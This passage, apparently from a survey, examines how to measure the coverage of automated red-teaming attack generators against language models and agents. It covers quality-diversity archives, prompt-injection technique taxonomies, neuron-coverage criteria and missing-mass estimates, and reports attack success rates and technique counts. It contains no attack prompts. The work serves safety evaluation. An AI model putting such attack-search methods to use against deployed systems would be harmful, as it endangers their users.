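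| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for success only | 58% | 63.9 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNet | 75% | 77.0 | 0.67 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 98% | 93.9 | 0.62 |

Plain reinforcement learning filled the fewest cells of any attacker in the table, but its prompts had the highest average score, so its QD-score was higher than Rainbow Teaming's. On two other targets, Wang and colleagues' system filled 96% and 98% of the cells, compared with 74% and 80% for GFlowNet. The comparison with the two evolutionary methods isn't quite even, because they started from the public prompts, while the trained attackers started from a set that another attack method had already improved.

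### A filled cell may contain a failed attack

The public prompts in the first row fill 12% of the cells with an average score of 0.12, so Llama Guard classified most of the replies as safe. The archive stores the best prompt found for a cell even if it fails. Archive coverage therefore differs from technique coverage, which requires at least one success.

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case. It uses MAP-Elites on a grid whose two numerical axes measure how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority it claims. A language model rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes, and each axis is divided into 25 steps, which makes 625 cells. Two other models score the target's reply in ten harm categories, and the highest category score is the prompt's quality score. The search started from 100 prompts and ran for 15,000 rounds against each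 target. A cell counts as a vulnerability if its quality score is above 0.5.

| Target | Cells filled | Cells above 0.5 | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 213.2 |

The paper's summary reports "up to 63% behavioral coverage", which is the figure for Llama 3 8B. The archive for GPT-5-Mini was fuller but contained no working attack. GPT-5-Mini also has a higher QD-score than GPT-OSS-20B, because 452 cells averaging 0.47 add up to more than 227 cells averaging 0.73. If only successful cells count, coverage is 59% for Llama 3 8B, 23% for GPT-OSS-20B and 0% for GPT-5-Mini.

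Counting successful cells instead of filled ones can also reverse a comparison of attackers. Against GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR, an older method in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt, filled 395 cells and MAP-Elites filled 227, but MAP-Elites had 146 successful cells to PAIR's 73. When Munshi and colleagues replaced their judges with a simple toxicity classifier, the number of successful cells on Llama 3 8B fell from 370 to 288, but archive coverage hardly changed. Wang and colleagues avoid relying on one threshold by plotting the share of archived prompts that score above each possible threshold.

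Some figures in *Manifold of Failure* call for caution. In the comparison on Llama 3 8B, the GCG method has 173 successful cells, which is more than the 45 cells (7.2% of the grid) it filled. Results also varied a lot between runs. In a shorter test with three runs per target, the number of successful cells for Mistral Large 3 averaged 146, with a standard deviation of 77.

The 370 successful cells don't correspond to 370 different techniques. Neighbouring cells differ by 0.04 on a language model's rating, so the same prompt could land in a different cell if the model rated it again. Different techniques also share a cell if they are equally indirect and claim equal authority. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that a two-dimensional grid loses information.

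### Lists, clusters and open-ended counts

A hand-made taxonomy reflects what its designers thought important. The alternative is to derive the kinds from data by clustering the embeddings of many attacks. *STAR* (2024) gives red-teamers specific instructions to steer them across the intended risks. It clustered dialogues from its own exercise, from Anthropic, and from a DEF CON event, along with real conversations that had been flagged as undesirable. It identified twenty clusters, and the exercises concentrated on different themes.

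Clusters can reveal groupings that nobody planned, but they may reflect subjects rather than techniques. For example, one *STAR* cluster covers personal information, financial data and celebrities. Clusters also can't show a gap that all the collections share, because a kind of attack that nobody tried produces no cluster. *STAR* compares coverage by looking at a two-dimensional map, which it describes once as showing low clustering relative to the other exercises and once as showing similar coverage and clustering.

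ASPIRE, a system by He and colleagues, uses named kinds of attack but lets the list grow. It counts successful triples of consequence, injection method and environment, and its ASR is the share of executed tests that succeed. He and colleagues report, as do Damianakis and Psounis, that the version that only refined known candidates had a higher ASR than the one that only explored, but found 24 triples rather than 81. The complete system, which does both, reached an ASR of 52.4% and found 96 triples.

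The difference in triples comes partly from the experiment's design. The refining version works only on candidates from an initial survey of the agent, so it had little chance to find anything else.

The list of triples is open-ended, so no share of it can be calculated, but He and colleagues do report shares for parts of the agents that can be listed in full. Their tests reached all 27 environments where an attacker could plant text and 60 of the 61 tools the agents use to read such text, but only 52 of the 90 tools they use to act. The same runs therefore give a coverage of 100%, 98% or 58%, depending on which parts are counted, and the paper's introduction mentions only the first two figures. The tests reached 25 of the 27 action tools on AgentDojo but only 27 of the 63 on AgentDyn, where tasks require longer sequences of steps.

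How defences rank also depends on what the evaluator counts. PI-Guard, a defence that detects injected text, lowered the attack success rate more than the defence MELON did on both benchmarks. But MELON removed 18 of the 96 triples, while PI-Guard removed only 12. Neither completely stopped any of the six injection methods.

### Comparing attackers that work in different ways

Damianakis and Psounis used a fixed taxonomy of techniques to compare attackers with little else in common. They tested three versions of their own system, AutoPI, and three existing attackers against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, in AgentDojo's 949 scenarios. The existing attackers were Climbing the Hill; PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies; and AutoDojo, which uses a language model to optimise its attacks. One version of AutoPI only refines the benchmark's fixed attack. Another makes one attempt for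 each sub-technique in the taxonomy. The full version does the same, then refines the attempts that failed.

| Attacker | ASR by scenario | Techniques, of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes | Vendi score of 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 | 5.9 |
| AutoPI, refinement only | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 | 9.7 |
| AutoPI, full | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 | 9.7 |
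| AutoPI, sweep only | 24.4% | 26 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| AutoDojo | not comparable | 21 | 18.9 | 3.4 |

AutoDojo has no comparable ASR because it skips the hardest of the benchmark's four groups of scenarios. The technique counts come from longer runs than the ASR figures do.

The clearest evidence of a trade-off between breaking more scenarios and using more techniques comes from the versions of AutoPI, because they use the same model to write attacks. In 529 attempts each, the refining version broke 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 techniques, and the full version broke 42.9% using 31. The refining version had found all 20 of its techniques by the hundredth attempt.

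Full AutoPI had no success with three of the 34 techniques, all of which worked for the existing attackers, and it succeeded with six that they did not. Together, the attackers succeeded with all 34, so if the labels are right, every missing technique in the table reflects a gap in the attacker rather than a strong target.

That inference isn't possible for a target that resists almost everything. Full AutoPI succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5 with nine techniques, and nobody knows whether any of the other 25 could work. Low technique coverage can therefore mean a narrow attacker or a robust target, and only comparison with other attackers helps to tell which.

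The Haiku result also rests on very few successes. Full AutoPI broke only six of 97 scenarios, and the benchmark's fixed attack alone broke four. Full AutoPI covered five of the six classes, while the existing attackers covered four, two and one. The abstract describes this as 25% to 400% higher coverage.

### Equal numbers of successes

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. For a fair comparison, Damianakis and Psounis draw random subsets of equal size from each attacker's successes and average the number of distinct techniques. If an attacker has S successes, and s of them use a given technique, the chance that a random subset of k includes that technique is

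1 − C(S − s, k) / C(S, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The expected number of techniques is the sum of these chances.

In the ten-family example, subsets of 20 attacks give the following values.

| Expected number of families | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all 100 attacks | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| In a random 20 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 2.8 |

C drops from ten families to fewer than A's three, because nine of its families have a single attack each.

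Damianakis and Psounis chose subsets of 98 successes because the benchmark's fixed attack, which succeeded least often, had only 98. At that size, full AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. AutoPI loses about eight techniques and PIMiner fewer than two, so AutoPI must have reached many of its techniques only a few times. When Damianakis and Psounis left out scenarios that the fixed attack could already break and compared 132 successes each, the lead was 5.2 techniques (26.0 to 20.8).

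With very small samples, the order reverses and PIMiner shows more techniques than full AutoPI. In random sets of eight successes on AgentDojo, PIMiner shows 14.3 techniques and full AutoPI 10.1. This is because PIMiner combines several techniques in each attack, and each one is counted, while AutoPI's attacks are simpler. AutoPI takes the lead only from about 60 successes. PIMiner also led in sets of eight successes on IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios, with 16.9 techniques against 8.8 for full AutoPI.

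A comparison of pairs of attacks doesn't grow with the sample in this way. Damianakis and Psounis measure how little the technique labels of two successful attacks overlap, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for no shared technique. The average on AgentDojo is 0.75 for full AutoPI, 0.60 for PIMiner and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. Damianakis and Psounis point out that this measure has the opposite bias, because attacks with few labels are less likely to share one. A fair summary would give both figures and the average number of labels per attack.

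### Where embeddings disagree with the counts

The technique count and the Vendi score (the effective number of distinct attacks) disagree most clearly on two versions of AutoPI. In sets of 98 successes, the sweep reaches 21.3 techniques and the refining version 14.9, but the refining version has the higher Vendi score, 8.0 against 6.7. Damianakis and Psounis had instructed the encoder used for these scores to represent a text's rhetorical strategy rather than its topic. With a second encoder and no such instruction, PIMiner has the highest Vendi score of all attackers, 13.9, followed by the refining version, Climbing the Hill and full AutoPI, which score between 10.6 and 11.8.

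Repetition probably explains part of this. Every version of AutoPI first tries the benchmark's fixed attack, which breaks 98 scenarios with one template. Those 98 make up over 40% of the sweep's 230 successes but a much smaller share of the refining version's. Near-identical texts lower a Vendi score but not a count of techniques. When Damianakis and Psounis removed those 98 scenarios, the sweep and full versions led with both encoders.

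On the reduced set of scenarios, the counts and the embeddings agree, which is good evidence that AutoPI's range isn't an artefact of the taxonomy. On the full set, the embeddings support only the weaker claim that AutoPI and PIMiner are both more varied than Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo. With the second encoder, even full AutoPI's lead over Climbing the Hill is doubtful.

### How much one success in a cell proves

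Technique coverage counts a technique that worked once the same as one that worked a hundred times. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill both cover all six classes of the taxonomy, but each had only one success in the class that contains role play and fiction, while full AutoPI had 16. Without that one success, each would cover five classes.

An evaluator can require more than one success before counting a family as covered. If the threshold is two, generator C's coverage in the ten-family example falls from ten families to one, while A and B keep their three and ten. The right threshold depends on the use. One success is enough to show that a weakness exists, but too few for a team that needs many training examples of each technique. An evaluator can also report how evenly the successes are spread. He and colleagues compute the entropy of the triples found, scaled so that 1 means an even spread.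 Across consequences, it was 0.90 with their strongest attacker model and 0.59 with a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, because the smaller model's successes were concentrated on fewer kinds of harm.

Labelling errors matter most for rare techniques, because a single false label is enough to count a technique as covered. Damianakis and Psounis therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 label each text three times in separate sessions, without telling it which attacker had written the text or which technique the attacker had intended. It also had to quote the passage that justified each label. They counted a label if at least two of the three sessions agreed, or all three for the few successes against Haiku. The Jaccard overlap between pairs of sessions was 0.84 for sub-techniques, 0.90 for techniques and 0.96 for classes.

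Three sessions of one model can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the labels are accurate. In a small check against human judgement, one of the two researchers settled 120 disputed labels on 64 texts. Judged by those decisions, 89% of the sub-techniques that a single session reported were correct, and it found 87% of those present. A safety filter also blocked some of the labelling requests, which removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of those of Climbing the Hill from the AgentDojo count. The count therefore misses any technique that appeared only in those scenarios.

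AutoPI also stops attacking a scenario as soon as one attack works, so techniques late in its fixed order get fewer chances. Of the 132 sub-techniques, 54 appear in none of full AutoPI's successes. Some may not work on this target, while others may have come too late in the order. Damianakis and Psounis are right that stopping early can only understate AutoPI's own coverage, but its effect on the comparison with other attackers is less certain. They count only the first success per scenario for every attacker, although Climbing the Hill made all 100 attempts on each scenario and may have had later successes with other techniques. Running every attacker to the end of its budget on a sample of scenarios, and labelling all the successes, would settle the question.

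The taxonomy's classes contain between three and eight techniques, so they count unequally towards technique coverage. An attacker that fails with every technique in the largest class loses 24% of its technique coverage, while one that fails with every technique in the smallest loses 9%. When coverage is measured by class, an attacker loses 17% for each class it fails with entirely. The differences in technique coverage reflect how finely the taxonomy's designers divided each class, not how dangerous or common the techniques are.

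### When the generator and the count share a taxonomy

AutoPI searches the same taxonomy used to measure its coverage, and Damianakis and Psounis also wrote that taxonomy. High coverage could therefore mean only that the system followed its instructions and the labelling model recognised the results.

Labelling the finished texts avoids the crudest form of this error, which is to credit AutoPI with whatever technique it was asked to use. Of the 132 scenarios that the sweep broke, only 78% had a successful attack that used the intended technique, and 73% had one that used the intended sub-technique. Only about 3% of the sweep's attacks copied from the taxonomy's own examples. The equal-sample comparison removes the effect of the number of successes, and the embeddings provide a check that uses no taxonomy.

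Coverage counts only the differences that the taxonomy recognises, and AutoPI was built to vary its attacks in exactly those ways. A rival's attacks might vary in ways that the taxonomy treats as the same technique. Embeddings could in principle detect such variety, but they also respond to wording, and on the full set of scenarios they don't clearly favour AutoPI. A stronger test would be to label all the attackers' successes with a taxonomy that none of them used, which would require no new attacks. Damianakis and Psounis accept that another taxonomy would give different coverage values and leave the comparison to future work.

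The same objection applies more strongly to Wang and colleagues, because the judges used to fill their archive also supplied the reward during training. The attackers could have learned to exploit GPT-4.1's quirks as a style judge rather than to vary their style. To test this, they had a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, assign the styles again. Their QD-scores fell by between 2% and 10%, but their system stayed ahead of reinforcement learning and GFlowNet on all three targets, so the attackers hadn't merely exploited those quirks. The test kept Llama Guard's scores and the same eleven styles, so it can't reveal errors in either.

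### Attacks that have no cell

A fixed list can't show that a generator has found a new kind of attack. Wang and colleagues' judge must choose one of eleven styles, so an attack in a twelfth style would count as one of the eleven or replace the prompt already stored there. The archive would look the same or slightly better, with no sign of the new style.

Lists of techniques also go out of date. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) built a taxonomy of attack strategies from interviews with people who attack language models. It claims to be exhaustive only for what those people described, and predicts that other strategies will have replaced many of them by the time of publication. When a list grows, coverage falls even if the generator stays the same. AutoPI covers 31 of 34 techniques (91%), but adding six that it had never tried would lower the figure to 78%.

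AutoPI's coverage also has no cells for combinations of techniques, and its sweep prompts for one sub-technique at a time. In related work that Damianakis and Psounis cite, the typical hand-written injection combined three techniques from two classes. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 possible pairs. A target might resist two techniques separately but fail when an attacker uses both, and finding such a pair would not raise a generator's count.

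The taxonomy deliberately covers only how the injected text is written, not where the attacker places it or what it is meant to achieve. The study also excludes strings found by numerical optimisation, altered images and altered sound. Full coverage of the taxonomy would therefore leave all of these untested.

ASPIRE's open list can record a consequence that nobody anticipated, but it relies on a language model to identify which consequences are new. If the model lists one consequence under two slightly different names, the count rises even though the tests found nothing more. He et al. instruct the model not to propose synonyms of consequences already on the list, but they don't report how often it does so anyway.

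A remedy for a fixed list that takes less work is to add a cell for successful attacks that fit none of the others, and have people read those attacks. The share of successes in that cell shows how much of the generator's successful output the list doesn't cover. It can't reveal kinds of attack that the generator has never produced, which require an estimate of missing mass.

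## Can coverage be measured inside a model instead of over its inputs?

The measures so far compare attacks with one another, with known attacks or with a list. Software testers can also look inside the program by measuring code coverage, which is the share of its statements or branches that at least one test executes. If no test has executed a statement, testers don't know whether it works, so they can look there next. A similar measure for neural networks might reveal untested parts of a target even if nobody knows which kinds of attack exist.

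The analogy between neurons and program statements is imperfect because a program with if-then branches runs only some of its statements for a given input, while a neural network computes every neuron for every input. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) describes the usual workaround. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its combined input is positive, so testers treat a neuron as active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero.

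### Neuron coverage and surprise

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage to estimate how much of a network's logic a set of tests has explored:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test / all neurons

Outputs are scaled from 0 to 1 within each layer, and the tester chooses the threshold t. Here is an invented network of six neurons with two tests.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
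|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on test 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output on test 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

At t = 0.5, the tests activate neurons 1, 2 and 5, so neuron coverage is 50%. At t = 0 it is 83%, and at t = 0.75 it is 17%. As with the cells of an archive, one success is enough to cover a neuron, and further tests that activate the same neuron don't raise coverage.

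Surprise adequacy compares a network's behaviour on each test input with its behaviour on the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, call the difference the input's surprise, and want tests to be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), one version uses a kernel density estimate to judge how likely the network was to have seen a similar input in training. Another measures the distance between the neuron outputs for the test and those for training examples. To measure coverage, the tester divides the range of surprise values into intervals and calculates the share that contain a test.

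Suppose the closest training example to test 1 differs from it only at neuron 2, where the output is 0.3 instead of 0.6, so the distance is 0.3. The closest example to test 2 has 0.4 at neurons 1 and 5 and otherwise agrees, so the distance is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into five intervals, the tests fall into two of them, and surprise coverage is 40%. A third test at a distance of 0.5 in a different direction would not raise coverage. Two unrelated families of attack can therefore share an interval if they are equally unusual.

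### What happened when researchers maximised neuron coverage

Early support for neuron coverage came partly from the observation that adding attacks to a test set tends to raise it. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the reverse: whether raising coverage gives better tests. They took two standard attacks, which change an image slightly until the network misreads it, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. For one of the attacks, the search then minimises

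attack loss + size of the change + λ × Σ KL(outputs of layer l ‖ uniform)

where the sum runs over the chosen layers. The last term penalises a layer in which a few neurons do most of the work, and λ sets its weight. They produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, which recognised digits or objects or steered a car. At a threshold of 0.2, neuron coverage rose by an average of 17% relative to the unaltered images.

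The attack success rate, or the share of altered images that the network got wrong, fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% with the term at its highest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues then computed how neuron coverage correlated with three properties of the test sets. They measured naturalness with the Inception score and FID, and class balance with the entropy of the network's predictions.

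| Property | Correlations computed | Strong and in the hoped-for direction | In the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 64 | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 64 | 1 | 44 |
| Balance between predicted classes | 64 | 3 | 21 |

The fall in success rate is the least surprising of these results, because almost any extra goal would make an attack less effective at its main one. The fall therefore doesn't prove that a test set with naturally high coverage is worse. A success rate also doesn't measure how many kinds of failure the tests found.

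Class balance is closer to that question. In a separate experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 images of each handwritten digit, all of which the network classified correctly, and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the network now classified 45% of the images as 8s. Images of an 8 already activate more neurons than other digits, so making every digit look like an 8 was an easy way to raise the score. Maximising coverage had caused something like mode collapse. Across all the test sets, though, most correlations with class balance were weak, so the experiment shows only that this can happen.

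Harel-Canada and colleagues give two reasons why neuron coverage fails. First, neurons work together, and a single neuron may respond to cats, foxes and cars, so an active neuron need not correspond to any one feature. Second, even if each neuron did detect one feature, full coverage requires only that each neuron be active once, while n neurons have 2ⁿ possible patterns of activity. For example, one picture containing a car and a stop sign would cover both detectors without testing either object alone.

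Other studies reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that improving coverage did not improve robustness. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained networks on tests from a coverage-guided generator. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that higher coverage didn't bring a matching improvement in the networks, and that the generator was less effective than an ordinary gradient-based attack. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier, more favourable results. Attacks lie almost everywhere in the space that these criteria divide up, so the earlier studies probably found faults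 because they searched for attacks, not because coverage was high.

### How defenders of the approach replied

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they don't call it useless. Similarly, a diversity score loses its value as evidence once it has been used as a reward.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that neuron criteria correlate little with the quality of a test set. They blame this on treating each neuron separately and propose a criterion based on the distribution of a whole layer's outputs. This answers the objection that neurons work together, but *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) reviews their criterion critically.

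Dola and colleagues object that white-box criteria, which measure activity inside the target, reward any input that produces unusual activity, including images no camera would take. Harel-Canada and colleagues had noticed the same problem in two older test generators, which sometimes turned driving scenes completely white and kept the original steering angle as the correct answer. Dola and colleagues therefore measure coverage inside a second model that has learned what realistic inputs look like.

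### Input distribution coverage

The second model is a VAE trained on the same data as the target. Its encoder turns each image into a short vector, in which each number ideally corresponds to one feature. Dola and colleagues' VAE used six numbers to describe each 4,096-pixel image in a set of simple shapes. Five appeared to represent horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the sixth was noise. The method does not need access to the target's internals.

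The calculation has five steps:

1. Discard tests that don't resemble the training data. Dola and colleagues score each input with the VAE, which gives a bound on its likelihood, then train the encoder further on that one input. If the score rises a lot, the input was foreign to the VAE.
2. Encode the remaining tests, and discard any whose vector is unusually close to the origin or far from it. The tester decides how much of the distribution to keep, say 95% for an ordinary system or 99.999% for a critical one.
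3. Drop the noise dimensions.
4. Divide each remaining dimension into bins.
5. Count the combinations of bins, for any t dimensions at a time, that at least one test reaches, and divide by the number of feasible combinations.

With four dimensions of ten bins each, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 full combinations. For t = 2, the tester looks only at pairs of dimensions. There are six pairs, each with 10 × 10 combinations of bins, which makes 600 in total if all are feasible. One test reaches six of them, one for each pair of dimensions, so covering all 600 takes at least 100 tests. If the dimensions are independent and the bins equally probable, 100 random tests would reach about 380 combinations, or 63%, while 100 copies of one test would reach only six, or 1%.

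The method is practical because it counts pairs. An earlier proposal, *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), also divided the dimensions of a VAE into sections, but required a test for every full combination. Dola and colleagues calculate that some of their datasets would have around 10⁸¹ combinations. They report that their measure rises with the number of tests that reveal faults and distinguishes between test sets better than the white-box criteria they compared it with.

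Filtering out unrealistic inputs may also filter out attacks. *TEASMA* (2023) notes that the measure counts only inputs from the learned distribution, whereas white-box criteria also count unusual ones. Whether unusual inputs should count depends on the threat model. Song and colleagues' attack space contains only realistic images, so a good filter would remove little of it. But an attacker can send a chatbot any text. GCG, for example, appends a string of characters found by numerical optimisation, and a filter trained on ordinary requests would probably reject such prompts first. An evaluator could still run the rejected inputs on the target and report how many succeed.

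A generator with the same kind of filter would never produce such attacks. The generator in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) keeps an input only if it exposes an error and a VAE can reconstruct it well enough.

Some attacks could pass the filter without adding to the measured coverage. If an attacker changes a photograph too slightly for the VAE to register, the altered picture falls into the same bins as the original, even though only the altered one fools the target. This happens because the bins describe variation in the data rather than in how the target fails. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) search a similar latent space for rare inputs that reveal faults, which helps with failures at the edge of the distribution but not outside it.

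### Do activations separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts?

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the older criteria to four language models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. The study could not use criteria that need each neuron's usual range, because finding those ranges would require running all the training data through the model. Storing the internal states for just 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes.

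They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and measured how much coverage grew when they added 500 paraphrases of those questions, 500 plain harmful requests, or 500 jailbreaks. Under a useful criterion, coverage should grow little for the paraphrases and a lot for the jailbreaks. The table gives the growth in the attention layers, averaged over the four models.

| Criterion | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
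|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| Neurons ever among the ten most active in a layer | 8% | 11% | 17% |
| Distinct patterns of most active neurons | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Clusters of activations | 24% | 23% | 46% |
| Yuan and colleagues' layer criterion | 3% | 2% | 44% |

The third criterion is useless here because nearly every prompt produced a new pattern, so it grew as much for paraphrases as for jailbreaks. Yuan and colleagues' criterion has the widest gap between the two, but its growth for jailbreaks ranged from 5% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 109% on the smallest model. Zhou and colleagues prefer the first two criteria because those were more stable.

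They also trained a small classifier to recognise jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each block of the model. Its accuracy averaged 93.6% over three models and six sets of prompts. It caught only 77% to 88.5% of GCG attacks, which they had kept out of the training data. On one of the models, it also misclassified 18% of a set of ordinary questions as attacks.

Activations clearly carry information that separates these jailbreaks from ordinary questions, but it is less clear that the information concerns safety. Coverage also grew for the two models without safety training, which have no refusals for a jailbreak to get around. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in the jailbreaks may be responsible. The criteria also worked best at the last token of the prompt, where coverage can't depend on whether the attack succeeds because the model hasn't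 started its reply. The differences between kinds of prompt mostly shrank as the model wrote more.

To measure coverage of the attack space, a criterion must grow more for 500 jailbreaks that use ten techniques than for 500 that use one. Separating attacks from questions is not enough. In the ten-family example, generator A could easily score higher than generator B on neuron coverage because A's wording varies more, even though B reaches more than three times as many families.

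### Safety directions and learned features

More recent work replaces neurons with units that should be easier to interpret. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACC* that most of what neurons encode has nothing to do with safety, so any change of subject raises neuron coverage. They want a criterion under which jailbreaks raise coverage but paraphrases and harmless prompts do not.

Their method runs a small calibration set of harmful prompts through the target and records the internal state h(x) at one layer. Principal component analysis then finds the directions v₁ to vₙ along which these states vary most. A new prompt's score on direction j is

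fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where μ is the average state over the calibration set. Three of the six criteria look at each direction separately, and the other three at combinations of directions. Wei and colleagues report that these criteria reward good jailbreak sets without being misled by redundant or invalid prompts, and that they respond to the variety of risk categories in a set.

That last result suggests that *RACC* is closer to goal coverage than to technique coverage. The tester chooses the calibration prompts to represent categories of harm, so the directions probably reflect what the attacker wants more than how the attack works. A technique that moves the model's state in some other direction would add little to the measured coverage. The calibration set therefore works much like a taxonomy, and any gaps in it become gaps in the measure.

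Coverage can also be measured in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses these features to generate varied training data. It counts the share of task-relevant features that the data activate, and proves that this gives "exact" feature coverage while clustering gives only an approximation. That result is true by definition, because the paper defines coverage in terms of those same features, so it can't show that the features match attack families. An evaluator could test this by having people sort successful attacks by technique and checking whether different techniques activate different features.

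### Does raising coverage find new failures?

Zhou and colleagues ran a small test of this on Llama 2 7B Chat. They began with five jailbreaks and had GPT-4 write ten variations of each per round, for five rounds. One version of the test started each later round from the variation that raised neuron coverage most, and the other started from a random variation. The coverage-guided version had 6 successes in the first round and 32 in the last, compared with 2 and 12 for the random version.

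The gap is large, but the experiment is weak evidence for coverage guidance. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, coverage affects only the choice of the next starting point, so the two versions should have done equally well in the first round. Instead, one had three times as many successes as the other, which suggests that chance matters a lot with five starting prompts. Random choice is also a weak baseline. Most attack systems choose what to rewrite by how close it came to succeeding, which doesn't require access to the target's internals.

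Zhou and colleagues call the test preliminary. They count successful prompts without sorting them by technique, so the 32 successes could be 32 versions of one trick. This possibility matters because coverage also rose with the digits that turned into 8s, even though the range of failures narrowed.

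## Can the attacks already found show how much has been missed?

An evaluator with only a generator's successful attacks can check how often they repeat. If the latest hundred attacks all repeat earlier kinds, the generator probably has few new kinds left to produce, but if most are new, it will probably produce more. Ecologists use the same clue to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Their estimators require no likelihood or reference set, but they do require a rule for deciding whether two attacks are of the same kind. The rule can come from a taxonomy, clusters of embeddings or human readers.

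### Duplicates in a batch

In a group of 23 people, two share a birthday about half the time, although the year has 365 days. In general, if a source has N equally likely outputs, a batch of s outputs contains a duplicate with a probability of about

1 − exp(−s(s − 1)/(2N))

This reaches one half when s is about 1.2 times the square root of N. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, run the calculation backwards to estimate how many different images a GAN can produce:

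1. Draw a batch of s images from the GAN.
2. Have a program flag the most similar pairs.
3. Look at the flagged pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches, and adjust s until about half of them contain a duplicate.

The number of different images is then on the order of s². Borji reports their result for two GANs trained on photographs of celebrities. At least half of the batches of about 400 images contained a duplicate, so each GAN could produce roughly 400², or 160,000, different faces, about 0.8 times the number of training photographs. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used a face-recognition network to flag the pairs. Its own GAN produced duplicates in more than half of batches of 250, which suggests about 60,000 different faces, but this was three times the size of its training set.

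The calculation assumes that all outputs are about equally likely. Arora and Zhang give an example where the calculation fails because one image has a probability of 10% and a huge number of others share the rest. A batch of 20 then contains a duplicate about 61% of the time, so the estimated total would be only a few hundred images. They argue that the calculation can go wrong only when probabilities are uneven in this way, and that such unevenness would itself be a fault in the GAN.

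The test estimates 1/Σp², because two random outputs match with probability Σp². This is the Vendi score of order 2 when duplicates have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. It can't exceed the number of distinct outputs, so a low result proves that the generator concentrates on a few of them, but the generator may still be able to produce others.

Attack families are usually few enough to count directly, so the test is more useful for scripts or scenarios within a family. A large result would not show how many families the generator covers, because it could produce 100,000 different attacks that all come from the same three families.

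### Kinds seen only once

Alan Turing devised the standard estimate of missing mass while working on Enigma codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a sample contains n attacks, and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

missing mass ≈ f₁/n

If we remove one attack from the sample, the remaining n − 1 contain no others of its kind exactly when that kind appears once in the full sample. So f₁/n is the share of attacks that would have been new if they had come last, which makes it a reasonable guess for the probability that the next attack will be new.

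A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n independent draws with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), and not at all with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

E[f₁/n] = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1) and E[missing mass] = Σ p(1 − p)^n

The estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use it to predict how often a language model will invent facts, from the share of facts that occur only once in its training data.

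In the ten-family example, neither A nor B has a family with only one attack, so their estimated missing mass is 0. C has nine such families, so its estimate is 9%, even though its batch already contains all ten families. C's batch is unusual. If each of its nine small families has a true probability of 1%, a batch of 100 would contain an average of 3.3 families with only one attack, so the estimate and the true missing mass would both average 3.3%.

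*Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) shows that the estimator's mean squared error is at most about 0.61/n for a sample of n attacks. The typical error is therefore at most about 7.8 percentage points for 100 attacks and 0.78 for 10,000. The worst case occurs when the attacks are spread evenly over slightly more kinds than there are attacks in the sample. With C's counts, Skorski's formula gives a typical error of about 3 points.

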